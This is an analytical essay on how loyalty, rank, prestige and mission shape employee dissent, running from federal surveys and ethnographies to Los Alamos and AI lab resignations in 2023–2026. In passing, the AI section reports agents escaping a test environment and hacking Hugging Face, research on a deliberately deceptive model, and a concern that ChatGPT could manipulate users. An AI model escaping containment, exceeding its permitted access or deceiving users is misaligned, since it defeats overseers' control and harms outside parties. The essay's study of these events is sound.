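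The experiments also left out one of the main advantages of rank, which is safety, because participants in a laboratory can't be fired. In the 1992 federal survey, higher-ranking employees cared less about protection from reprisals. Once Kennedy accounted for this in *Power and Dissent*, rank no longer predicted whether people who had seen wrongdoing reported it. Senior witnesses apparently reported more because they were less afraid. Experiments that remove this fear for everyone can show whether leaders tend to go along with the group, but not whether a secure position makes them more willing to speak up.

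This may explain why leaders objected less in the lying game, while senior federal employees who noticed wrongdoing reported it more often. Another possible explanation is that only the survey excluded people who saw nothing wrong. Every participant in the game knew that the group planned to lie, but some may not have thought it wrong. The survey counted federal employees as witnesses only if they had already concluded that an activity was illegal or wasteful. A leader who considered the lie harmless would therefore count as a silent participant in the experiment, but not as a witness in the survey. The takeover game suggests that leaders do judge their group's choices more kindly, though Kennedy didn't ask about this in the lying game.

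All of the dissent in Kennedy's group experiments was also internal. Participants could disagree in the chat room, but they couldn't warn the other group or tell the experimenter. A leader who votes with her group for the sake of harmony might still refuse to help deceive an outsider who asks her directly, and a leader who argues with her group might still keep its secret. The experiments don't show how rank affects public dissent, where both the damage to the organization and the risk to the speaker are usually greater.

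Kennedy expected the effect of rank to grow with time, because people absorb an organization's values over the years. But in the federal survey, which recorded how long each employee had worked for the government, the link between rank and dissent was no stronger among long-serving employees than among newer ones. The test is imperfect, because someone with twenty years of service may have become an executive last month, and people who came to dislike the government's values may have left. Still, the result doesn't support the assumption that rank affects people much more strongly over a career than it does in an hour.

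## Studies inside elite and mission-driven workplaces

Ethnographers spend months or years watching a group's members work and listening to them talk. This is a good way to learn how an employer wins loyalty, but it doesn't reliably show how much that loyalty reduces dissent. A researcher who sees a consultant keep quiet can't know what she would have done at a firm that flattered her less. The researcher also misses people who disliked the firm enough to leave early. Most of these researchers were studying something other than dissent, so conclusions about dissent drawn from their work are largely inference.

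### How an employer becomes part of the self

*The best and the brightest* (Alvesson and Robertson, 2006) examines four consulting firms in the UK and Sweden. At all four, senior members used business strategy and symbols to persuade staff that they belonged to an elite. Recruiting from famous universities, as top consulting firms do, can help with this. It flatters the people hired and reassures clients, who can't easily judge advice before they pay for it.

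Consultants who think they are among the best need less supervision because sloppy work or leaving work early would threaten their opinion of themselves, so they discipline themselves. Alvesson and Robertson found that the firms could trust consultants to act in the firm's interests. Consultants wanted to meet high standards and often worked very long days. The elite identity also helped the firms attract and keep people.

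Consultants gained a fairly secure sense of who they were, which helped them cope with ambiguous projects and skeptical clients. That security could discourage or encourage dissent. A consultant who gets her confidence from the firm has more to lose by deciding that it is dishonest, but a confident person may also find it easier to tell a partner that he is wrong. A consultant trying to serve the firm's interests could either hide a misleading report or stop it.

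Long hours can strengthen attachment to an employer as well as result from it. Alexandra Michel's *Dualism at Work* describes thirteen years of research on two Wall Street banks, and her *Embodying the Market* (2023) draws on seventeen years inside such banks. The two banks talked openly about autonomy and work-life balance, but less visible controls acted on bankers' bodies and sped up their work, and the bankers felt they had chosen the pace themselves. For example, a free dinner for anyone still at their desk at eight could keep people late without an order to stay.

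A banker who thinks it was her own idea to work all weekend has nobody else to blame for it, whereas one whose boss ordered it can resent the boss. Cognitive dissonance theory suggests that someone who has given up her evenings and friendships for a bank also has a strong motive to believe that the bank deserves them. Long hours may also leave her with few friends outside the bank who could offer a different view of it. Michel's findings make these effects plausible, but don't show how often they occur.

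Being able to leave does not seem to protect people from this kind of pressure. Lupu and Empson point out in *Illusio and overwork* that studies of exploited workers have traditionally assumed that managers have power over people with few alternatives. Yet accountants in large firms overwork even though they are highly educated, fairly well paid and mobile, and have a chance of becoming partners. *Illusio* is the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's word for being so absorbed in a game that one takes for granted that its prizes are worth winning.

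This suggests that people with good outside offers won't necessarily behave independently. But a partnership is also worth a lot of money, so some accountants may be overworking in the hope of earning one. Overwork also mainly hurts the employee and her family, while silence about a dangerous product can hurt strangers, so someone might accept years of overwork and still refuse to stay silent.

### Going along without believing

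Gideon Kunda's *Engineering Culture* (1992) is an ethnography of a large, successful technology company he calls Tech. Popular management books admired Tech for replacing bureaucracy with a strong culture that supposedly led employees to excellent work and personal fulfillment. The company wrote this culture down and rehearsed it at events Kunda calls presentational rituals.

Kunda studied normative control, which means shaping what employees believe and feel so that they want to do what the company needs. *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, a Talking About Organizations podcast discussion of the book, notes the irony that Tech praised self-determination but used rewards and penalties to enforce a particular kind of autonomy, in which people worked as hard as they could and damaged their own lives.

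As the sociologist W. Richard Scott summarizes the book, employees often knew that the company was manipulating them, and they kept a mental distance from its official beliefs. The pressure still affected them.

An engineer who works every weekend but privately laughs at the company's slogans looks the same from the outside as one who believes them, but the two may stay silent for different reasons. When the company ships a faulty product, the believer may not see a problem. The skeptic may see it clearly but think that objecting is pointless, or feel that her private jokes already clear her of responsibility. Packer expects people who identify weakly with a group to disengage as the skeptic does.

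Employees who believe in the company and those who only act as if they do might behave differently after they leave. A skeptic who was acting could start criticizing the company as soon as it stopped paying her, while a believer would first have to change her mind. Researchers could test this by interviewing the same employees before they resign and again a year or two later. We can't tell from Kunda's study of a single company how many of its engineers were believers and how many were acting.

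### A famous name as part of the pay

Bankers and consultants can also use an employer's prestige elsewhere. Matthew Bidwell, a management professor, told Knowledge at Wharton that his MBA students talk about becoming an "MBB", short for McKinsey, Bain and BCG, the three highest-status consulting firms. They speak of these employers as an identity as well as a workplace.

In *I Used to Work at Goldman Sachs!*, Bidwell, Won and colleagues (2015) used survey data on investment banking careers to study how a firm's status affects pay. They argue that high-status firms can hire more able people than other firms without paying them their full value at first, because later employers treat the firm's name as a sign of ability. But the name also helps employees bargain for more, so high-status firms must raise pay faster as their staff gain experience.

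Suppose a graduate's work is worth $150,000 a year to any bank. A little-known bank has to pay her nearly all of that, but a famous one can offer $130,000. After three years at the famous bank, she has given up $60,000. If having its name on her résumé then lets her earn $15,000 more a year, she recovers the money in four more years and is ahead after that.

A prestigious name should therefore make leaving easier, though it is less clear whether that helps dissent. The employees who care most can easily leave instead of complaining, which is the loss that worried Hirschman, but those who stay can threaten to resign more credibly.

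Criticizing the firm in public could reduce the value of its name, but perhaps not by much. Other employers value the name because the firm is hard to get into, and people who think a bank is greedy may still believe that it hires clever graduates. If a scandal cut the graduate's advantage from $15,000 a year to $12,000, losing $3,000 a year would hardly stop someone who thought the bank was stealing from pensioners. She has more to fear from future employers who conclude that she might criticize them too, a risk she would face even if her old employer were obscure.

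But prestige also supports people's self-esteem. If a critic persuades the public that her famous employer is corrupt, her friends will think less of the years she spent there. High pay doesn't compensate for this very well, since it may be part of why those years look bad.

Bidwell and colleagues studied pay and hiring, so their data can't show whether prestige makes people more or less critical. Counting critics in the news wouldn't show this either, because journalists would rather quote someone from Goldman Sachs than someone from a small regional bank. Famous firms would therefore appear to produce more critics even if their staff were no more willing to speak out.

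### What a calling costs

Zookeepers are another example of people who accept lower pay for something they value. For *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed zookeepers in the United States, developed hypotheses from the interviews, and tested them in a survey of keepers from 157 zoos in the US and Canada. This design is stronger than observation alone because the survey could have contradicted their interpretation of the interviews.

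Many keepers described their work as a calling, in a sense closer to the Protestant reformers' idea of a duty than to today's common idea of a fulfilling job. Keepers with a calling identified strongly with their work and occupation and found more meaning in them. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty, to sacrifice pay, free time and comfort for it, and to hold their zoo to a higher standard. BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices* adds that the work can be dangerous and physically demanding.

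The sacrifices suggest that a calling weakens an employee's bargaining position. A zoo director who knows that keepers would work for almost nothing has little reason to fear they will quit. Experience at a famous bank can raise a banker's pay at the next bank, but a keeper who leaves zoos altogether gives up working with the animals, and her experience may be worth little elsewhere. The keeper is therefore probably slower to leave than the banker, and her complaints probably carry less weight.

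The higher standard would have the opposite effect. A keeper may tolerate a cold staff room but still object if the elephant house is cold. If so, people with a calling complain less about their own treatment and more about the treatment of those they serve, as research on ideological contracts would predict. A survey that measured only whether employees complain could miss both changes.

The keepers identified with their work and occupation, which exist at other zoos too, so they can turn against a zoo for the animals' sake. Turning against an employer is harder for people who have shifted their loyalty to the organization itself, as the public employees in the Korean study may have done.

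A keeper can hold her zoo to a higher standard without criticizing it in public. If she publicly accuses it of neglect, she may lose access to the animals she is trying to protect. That risk could make her less likely to speak out than an equally angry colleague who cares less about the animals.

### When everyone is assumed to be good

Research on charities looks more directly at misconduct in organizations with a mission. *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2023), by Isabel de Bruin Cardoso and colleagues, draws on interviews with 34 staff and volunteers of nongovernmental organizations (NGOs). The researchers identified 151 cases of unethical behavior, which they sorted into 17 types. They then looked for signs of what they call the NGO halo effect, in which people glorify their organization's mission, morals or members, and linked 92 percent of the cases to it.

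| Mechanism | How it leads to misconduct | Share of cases | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral justification | The mission is so good that it excuses bad means | 22% | 33 |
| Moral superiority | The organization's own values outrank laws and ordinary norms | 25% | 38 |
| Moral naivety | Colleagues are good people, so nobody needs to check on them | 45% | 68 |
| Not linked to the halo | | 8% | 12 |

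Moral naivety was by far the most common mechanism. It affects the first step toward dissent, which is noticing misconduct. A manager who never checks a devoted colleague's expense claims won't find any fraud in them, so she never has to excuse it or decide whether to report it. De Bruin Cardoso warns elsewhere that assuming colleagues will always act ethically leads people to underestimate the need for oversight, and recommends codes of conduct and whistleblowing procedures. An organization that trusts everyone may have no way to report misconduct, so an employee who does notice some may not know whom to tell.

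The 92 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers proposed the three mechanisms in advance and then judged whether each case fit one of them. Trusting a colleague too much, thinking that rules are for other people and letting ends justify means are also common in ordinary businesses. If researchers sorted 151 cases from banks in the same way, they might link most to similar attitudes. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much misconduct the halo adds. The interviews also exclude misconduct that nobody noticed, which may include cases where colleagues were too trusting to see it.

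De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein (2025), in *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, developed the first questionnaire to measure the halo and found that it was significantly associated with unethical behavior. More questionable conduct was associated with idealizing the mission, with idealizing the organization's values and with idealizing its people. But some of the association could come from misconduct leading to idealization, because a person who has already bent the rules has a motive to believe that the cause was worth it.

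Strong belief is also so common in charities that it may be hard to study there. Rotterdam School of Management's *New research reveals how charities’ moral goodness is associated with their unethical* describes a 2023 survey of 256 charity employees, who strongly believed that their cause was "sacred" and "extraordinarily important". If nearly everyone in a sample believes this, researchers have few doubters to compare them with. They would learn more by also surveying people who do similar work without a sacred cause, for example by comparing an aid agency's warehouse staff with the staff of a commercial delivery company.

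### Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

The Manhattan Project, the secret American-led program that built the first atomic bombs, is an example of a mission that lost its original purpose. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to its Los Alamos laboratory with the British team in early 1944 because he wanted the Allies to have a bomb in case Germany built one. He left that December, after it became clear that Germany had abandoned the attempt. He explained his decision in a 1985 essay, part of which appears online as *Rotblat Account*.

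Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and Rotblat asked why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought they should debate the bomb's use only after the first test. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off the debate until peace. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat wrote that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

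None of these reasons is loyalty to Los Alamos. Curiosity and ambition could keep a scientist at a laboratory she didn't care about. The argument about Japan is closer to the effect of a mission, because it gave scientists a new purpose before they had to conclude that the work was finished. Postponement may also have mattered, since a scientist who planned to object after the test, or after the war, could keep building the bomb and still believe he had a conscience.

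Rotblat's account of other people's motives is imperfect evidence. Security officials forbade him to discuss the matter after he announced that he was leaving, so he relied on earlier conversations and on much later ones. By the time of the later conversations, everyone knew about the bombing of Hiroshima, and his colleagues had reason to remember their motives as respectable.

Historians have also questioned Rotblat's account of his departure. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the argument of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British pushed him out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was in a dispute with the British over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris. James Chadwick, the head of the British team, could simplify matters by removing its non-British members, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. Rotblat's wife was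 also trapped in Poland, and he warned that he had left "personal elements" out of his essay. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, called the departure "far more complicated than the moralistic account" but "no less noble".

A famous remark by Groves probably mattered less to Rotblat's decision to leave than it seems to. Rotblat recalled hearing him say at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Groves did visit Los Alamos twice that month, according to the historian Stan Norris in a comment on Wellerstein's post. But Rotblat stayed for about eight more months. He later told a contributor to The New York Review of Books that the remark shocked him, but that he left because of the intelligence about Germany.

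Even by his own account, Rotblat did not dissent publicly when he left. Officials threatened to arrest him if he told colleagues his reasons, so he said he was worried about his wife. Only a small circle could have recognized his resignation as a protest until the story became public about forty years later.

Other scientists on the British team became British citizens to join the project, but Rotblat refused because he felt obliged to go home after the war and rebuild Polish science, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. Such a strong tie elsewhere may make it easier to leave. But his Polish citizenship also gave Chadwick a reason to want him gone, so we can't tell from this case whether weaker loyalty led Rotblat to leave.

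Comparing Los Alamos with the project's laboratory at the University of Chicago is more informative than one man's departure. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes Los Alamos as a race against the clock, in which few people asked whether to continue. Richard Feynman, who worked there, later said that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. In Chicago the main technical problems were largely solved, and scientists had time to discuss what would follow. Younger staff held seminars even though the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes.

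In June 1945, seven Chicago scientists led by James Franck sent the government a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan and proposing that the bomb first be demonstrated in an uninhabited place. There was very little organized dissent at Los Alamos. Both laboratories belonged to the same secret project, so attachment to that project doesn't readily explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that the Chicago scientists had more time to think, but the groups also differed in other ways, including who led them and whether their work was still urgent. A wartime military program is also a poor model for a technology company, whose staff can resign and talk to reporters without facing the same threats.

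The Chicago scientists dissented internally, in a top-secret report that went to the Secretary of War through the laboratory's director, Arthur Compton. He attached a covering memo that Byers reads as an attempt to weaken the report. Compton also sat with Robert Oppenheimer and two other leading physicists on the panel that advised the government, and four days later the panel endorsed using the bomb. These were the scientists closest to the decision, and their support is what we might expect if rank makes people adopt an organization's view. But Compton's seat on the panel may not have changed his mind, because Byers shows that his political beliefs already differed sharply from those of Franck's group.

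## What AI lab staff have done and said, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, several researchers at AI labs have spoken out, some as they left and others while staying in their jobs. The evidence comes from press reports and the researchers' own posts, so it is less complete than a federal survey, but it covers workplaces where loyalty, status and mission are all unusually strong.

Researchers can warn that AI could kill everyone, or ask the whole industry to slow down, without accusing their own employer of doing anything wrong. Loyalty should make that accusation the hardest of the three to make.

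### The staff who wanted their boss back

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. Over the next few days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed even though he had voted to remove Altman as a member of the board. Altman returned as chief executive within a week.

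This is the largest revolt at any AI lab by headcount. About nine in ten employees openly defied the people legally in charge. But loyalty probably encouraged them to sign, because they could see themselves as saving OpenAI from its board. The directors could also have said they were saving OpenAI, since their legal duty was to the mission of the nonprofit that controlled the company.

Employees with shares to sell also had a financial reason to sign, even if they didn't care who ran the company. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale looked doubtful without Altman. Some employees also told Business Insider that colleagues had pressed them to sign. Once 700 people had signed, those who hadn't were a small and conspicuous minority.

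We can't separate the effects of loyalty, money and social pressure, because all three gave staff a reason to sign the letter. It shows that AI staff will defy authority in public when little holds them back, but it is weak evidence of what they do when they disagree with a boss they like.

### Speaking on the way out

Jan Leike had that kind of disagreement. He and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024).

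Leike held high rank and criticized his own employer by name, so rank does not stop everyone from speaking out. But he did it while leaving, and he could do similar work elsewhere. A rival with a similar mission lets a researcher leave an employer and keep working for the same cause. It also makes leaving an easy substitute for arguing, which was Hirschman's worry. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that, by a former researcher's count, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August. The count doesn't show how many of them had objected to anything before they left.

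In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies that might be at fault. VentureBeat also quoted their complaint that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. Some signatories said they feared retaliation.

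| Signatories | Named | Anonymous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Former OpenAI | 5 | 2 |
| Current OpenAI | 0 | 4 |
| Former Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |
| Current Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |

All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, while most of the former ones gave their names. That looks more like fear than loyalty, because anonymity protects people from their employer but doesn't relieve guilt about criticizing it. Someone who felt that criticism was a betrayal would have had little reason to sign at all. However, the numbers are very small, and the table doesn't include people who kept quiet out of loyalty.

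Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for calling OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The complaint is fair, but the signatories could hardly have disclosed much without breaking the agreements they were protesting.

Former employees also led the next challenge. Fortune reported that in 2025 a group of them appealed to California's attorney general, who oversees charities in the state, over OpenAI's plan to escape its nonprofit's control. The plan needed his approval. The mission was of practical use to the critics because they could ask a public official to enforce it.

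### Two resignations in one week

On February 9, 2026, Mrinank Sharma announced that he was leaving Anthropic and posted his letter to colleagues, in which he warned that the world was in peril. He had worked there since 2023 and had led the Safeguards Research Team since it formed in early 2025. In *Doom and Gloom*, Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", though he saw hints of internal tension in it. Sharma later wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected so many people to read the letter.

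Two days later Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay. She had "deep reservations" about the company's emerging plans for advertising, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). CNN (2026) quoted her as saying that ChatGPT could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

Hitzig objected in a newspaper to a decision her employer was making. Sharma, who ran a team, wrote a letter that named no decision outsiders could check. His rank may have made him vaguer, but the reason could also be a confidentiality agreement, a wish to spare friends who were staying, or some other difference between the two people.

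Journalists grouped both departures with several others that week, including those of two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Some people leave a lab in protest and others leave for a better offer, so the number of departures is a poor measure of dissent.

### A petition that the bosses signed

"Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28, 2026, had over 1,100 signatures from AI company staff at launch and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*. They asked for the means to slow automated AI development, not for an immediate slowdown.

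A thousand employees signed a call for brakes on their own industry. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. An Anthropic engineer who signed was therefore agreeing with her boss rather than challenging him, and if anything might have felt awkward about not signing.

The statement still shows that many staff thought competition was pushing development too fast, and that they would sign their names to that view when their leaders had done so too. It doesn't show how many would have signed against their leaders' wishes.

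### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon resigned in the second week of September 2026. He was 27 and had spent about three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a long post on X he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He suggested that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*.

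He left Anthropic after four months. He told Axios that employees there had to stay six months before any equity vested, so he kept none. He still held equity in OpenAI from his previous job. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in the interview, which Mills (2026) published in *Scoop*.

Coxon's financial interests mostly ran against what he was saying, so the common suspicion that warnings about extremely powerful AI are advertising by people who own shares in it doesn't fit him well. He no longer stood to profit from Anthropic. He still held equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which could benefit from bad news about Anthropic. But he criticized OpenAI as well, and a ban on better models would hurt both companies.

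How big a sacrifice this was for him depends on the size of the grant and on what his OpenAI shares were worth, since someone who is already wealthy can more easily give up a grant.

Coxon's case is also a weak test of loyalty to an employer. Four months isn't long to come to identify with a company, and his complaint covered both labs he had worked for. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. They gave up less equity than he did, or none, but they were probably more attached to their employers.

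He also exposed no wrongdoing, so his resignation was public dissent about the company's strategy rather than whistleblowing in Near and Miceli's sense. The headline on Mills's article calls him a whistleblower, but he told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coxon said such incidents had raised his concern, but no single discovery made him leave. He described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped. Surveys that ask what people would do if they found wrongdoing are badly suited to this kind of dissent, because there may never be a moment when they find it.

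### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Later public statements by Anthropic staff fit the theory of silent insiders less well. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, posted in a personal capacity that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

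Both men had rank, professional standing, a famous employer and a mission, and both posted under their own names while employed. Their posts show that these ties do not reliably keep people quiet.

But their colleagues at Anthropic had been discussing the same fears for some time. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote in a group chat after Coxon's post, according to a New York Times article that The Irish Times reprinted. In Hollander's terms, a statement that colleagues already agree with uses up few idiosyncrasy credits. Hubinger's estimate was also not far from others in his field. Nolan points out that a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, found a typical estimate of 5 percent for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

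The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that the estimate was a personal judgment and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower. Whether or not the estimate is correct, it matters for the question of dissent that Hubinger could state it without first being forced out.

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Kennedy found that higher-ranking federal employees perceive less wrongdoing, but both claims can be true, because someone can believe that AI is dangerous without believing that their own company is misbehaving. If a director were terrified of the technology but convinced that her lab handles it better than anyone else would, her fear would make her more loyal. Marks was also giving his impression rather than survey results, and senior staff may be more concerned because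 the people who worried most about AI joined the labs early.

Other employed researchers followed. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". By the end of that week, Amodei had published an essay calling for a slower pace and Altman had quickly agreed. Altman had already told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people who attended. Employees who called for a joint slowdown were therefore no longer contradicting their chief executives' stated positions.

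### Using leverage from inside

Some employees urged top executives at their companies to pause development until better safeguards existed. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group meant to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She suggested that staff considering leaving should also ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Her suggestion is Hirschman's argument about voice, except that a coalition can make a threat to leave more credible than any one member could.

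The most respected researchers may be able to influence their employer without a coalition. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who had clashed with company strategy and criticized it online. Competition for them had pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers and employees told Curi that they had helped bring about this change.

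This is the best evidence in the record that status can free people to object. The researchers challenged decisions by their own company, some of them in public, and the company changed course. Graham's theory fits this better than Kennedy's.

I would not give the researchers all of the credit, however, and neither does Curi.

Sources close to the companies told her that executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI and to scrutiny of the safety incidents. Supporting a tolerable bill made commercial sense once some regulation seemed inevitable. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomed internal debate but ultimately based its policy positions on what it saw in its own technology.

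### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers. It did not name them, but press reports identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Some of the conduct involved an outside organization that evaluates AI models.

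In the preceding weeks, all three had posted about the dangers of AI. On September 11, less than three weeks before he lost his job, Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

A week after the announcement, the three published a letter disputing their dismissals. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and had talked with board members and senior executives about their dealings with outside groups. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Wang had told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email, and the three denied being the source of a news story about OpenAI's new model designs. They feared that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

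OpenAI replied the next day that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said it tolerated good-faith mistakes and had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers called the official reasons pretexts and the company denied it.

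The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The researchers' posts make retaliation look only slightly more likely, because so many safety researchers were posting similar things that September that almost any three OpenAI dismissed would have had some critical posts. Steele had called for a slowdown and was not among the three. But *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) connects the three to the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, which gave them knowledge that most outspoken colleagues lacked.

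The firings could discourage dissent even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. The remaining employees can't inspect the evidence, so they have to guess which behavior could get them fired. Wang told them that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next", so a cautious employee might stop doing both.

The letter also suggests that its signatories were loyal, though their loyalty did not save their jobs. They described themselves as "immensely proud to have been part of the team" and claimed to have acted in line with OpenAI's mission. They are the kind of dissenters that Packer's normative conflict model predicts.

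David Robinson, a key figure on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, quit the week before the firings were reported. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Like Leike, he was a senior employee who published direct criticism of OpenAI on leaving.

### Why a careful lab might have to stay ahead

Coxon and Marks both mentioned the belief that less responsible rivals will build dangerous AI if a careful lab doesn't build it first. Anthropic has relied on a version of this idea for years. Its founders left OpenAI to start a company that put safety first, and they argued that safety research requires access to the most advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described Hubinger in 2023 trying to build a deliberately deceptive model to find out whether standard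 training would remove the deception, an experiment that requires a capable model.

The argument about racing goes further, because it requires the lab to lead, not just keep up. Suppose a careful lab has a chance *p* of leading, and the risk of catastrophe is *a* if it leads and *b* if a rival does. The overall risk is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. With made-up values of 50 percent for *p*, 10 percent for *a* and 20 percent for *b*, that comes to 15 percent.

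Now suppose an employee criticizes the lab in public, customers and recruits go elsewhere, and the lab's chance of leading falls to 40 percent. The overall risk of a global catastrophe then rises to 16 percent. If she accepts these numbers, she will conclude that her criticism added a percentage point to that risk, and keeping quiet will start to look like a moral duty. This is how Bandura's moral justification works, though the argument could also be correct.

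Changing the assumptions changes the answer a good deal.

| Situation | *p* | *a* | *b* | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody speaks | 50% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Criticism only slows the lab | 40% | 10% | 20% | 16% |
| Criticism slows the lab and makes it more careful | 40% | 7% | 20% | 14.8% |
| The lab speeds up, and so the whole race gets riskier | 60% | 12% | 22% | 16% |

An employee can accept the lab's mission and still speak up if she thinks her criticism will improve the lab's conduct. If racing makes every lab less careful, pushing ahead can raise the risk even when the more careful lab wins.

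The argument also discourages some kinds of criticism more than others. Criticizing only one's own lab helps its rivals, while asking every lab to slow down leaves *p* about the same. A believer in the mission can therefore sign a petition about the industry with a clear conscience, but complaining about her own lab's safety tests feels like sabotage. This could explain why so much of what employed researchers said in 2026 concerned the technology or the race. Fear of being fired would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which was responsible.

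Amodei defends Anthropic's approach as a "race to the top", in which other companies adopt the leading developer's safety advances. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic has brought in external evaluators, and OpenAI has since announced that it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, as thezvi notes in *AI #197*. But both companies were under heavy public pressure by then, so OpenAI might have done this without Anthropic's example.

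### What Shaya Zarkesh saw after leaving

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led its internal research infrastructure team. He left around September 2026, and on December 1 he published a 4,000-word letter to his former colleagues. Faisal (2026) summarizes his argument most fully in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*.

He thinks Anthropic's belief that only it will take the right precautions creates "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead". But "the more charitable Anthropic becomes in its view of its competitors," he wrote, the harder it is to justify going faster on safety grounds. In the example above, lowering the rival's risk from 20 percent to 12 percent reduces the harm from criticism from 1 percentage point to 0.2. Staff who want to believe in the lab therefore have a motive to keep believing that its rivals are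 reckless.

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic first questioned whether it should work on capabilities at all, then accepted staying near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually became comfortable pushing toward models that help build their successors. He also argues that the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to model capabilities, removed earlier commitments to pause under certain conditions. If employees rely on specific promises to challenge their employer, rewriting those promises makes that somewhat harder.

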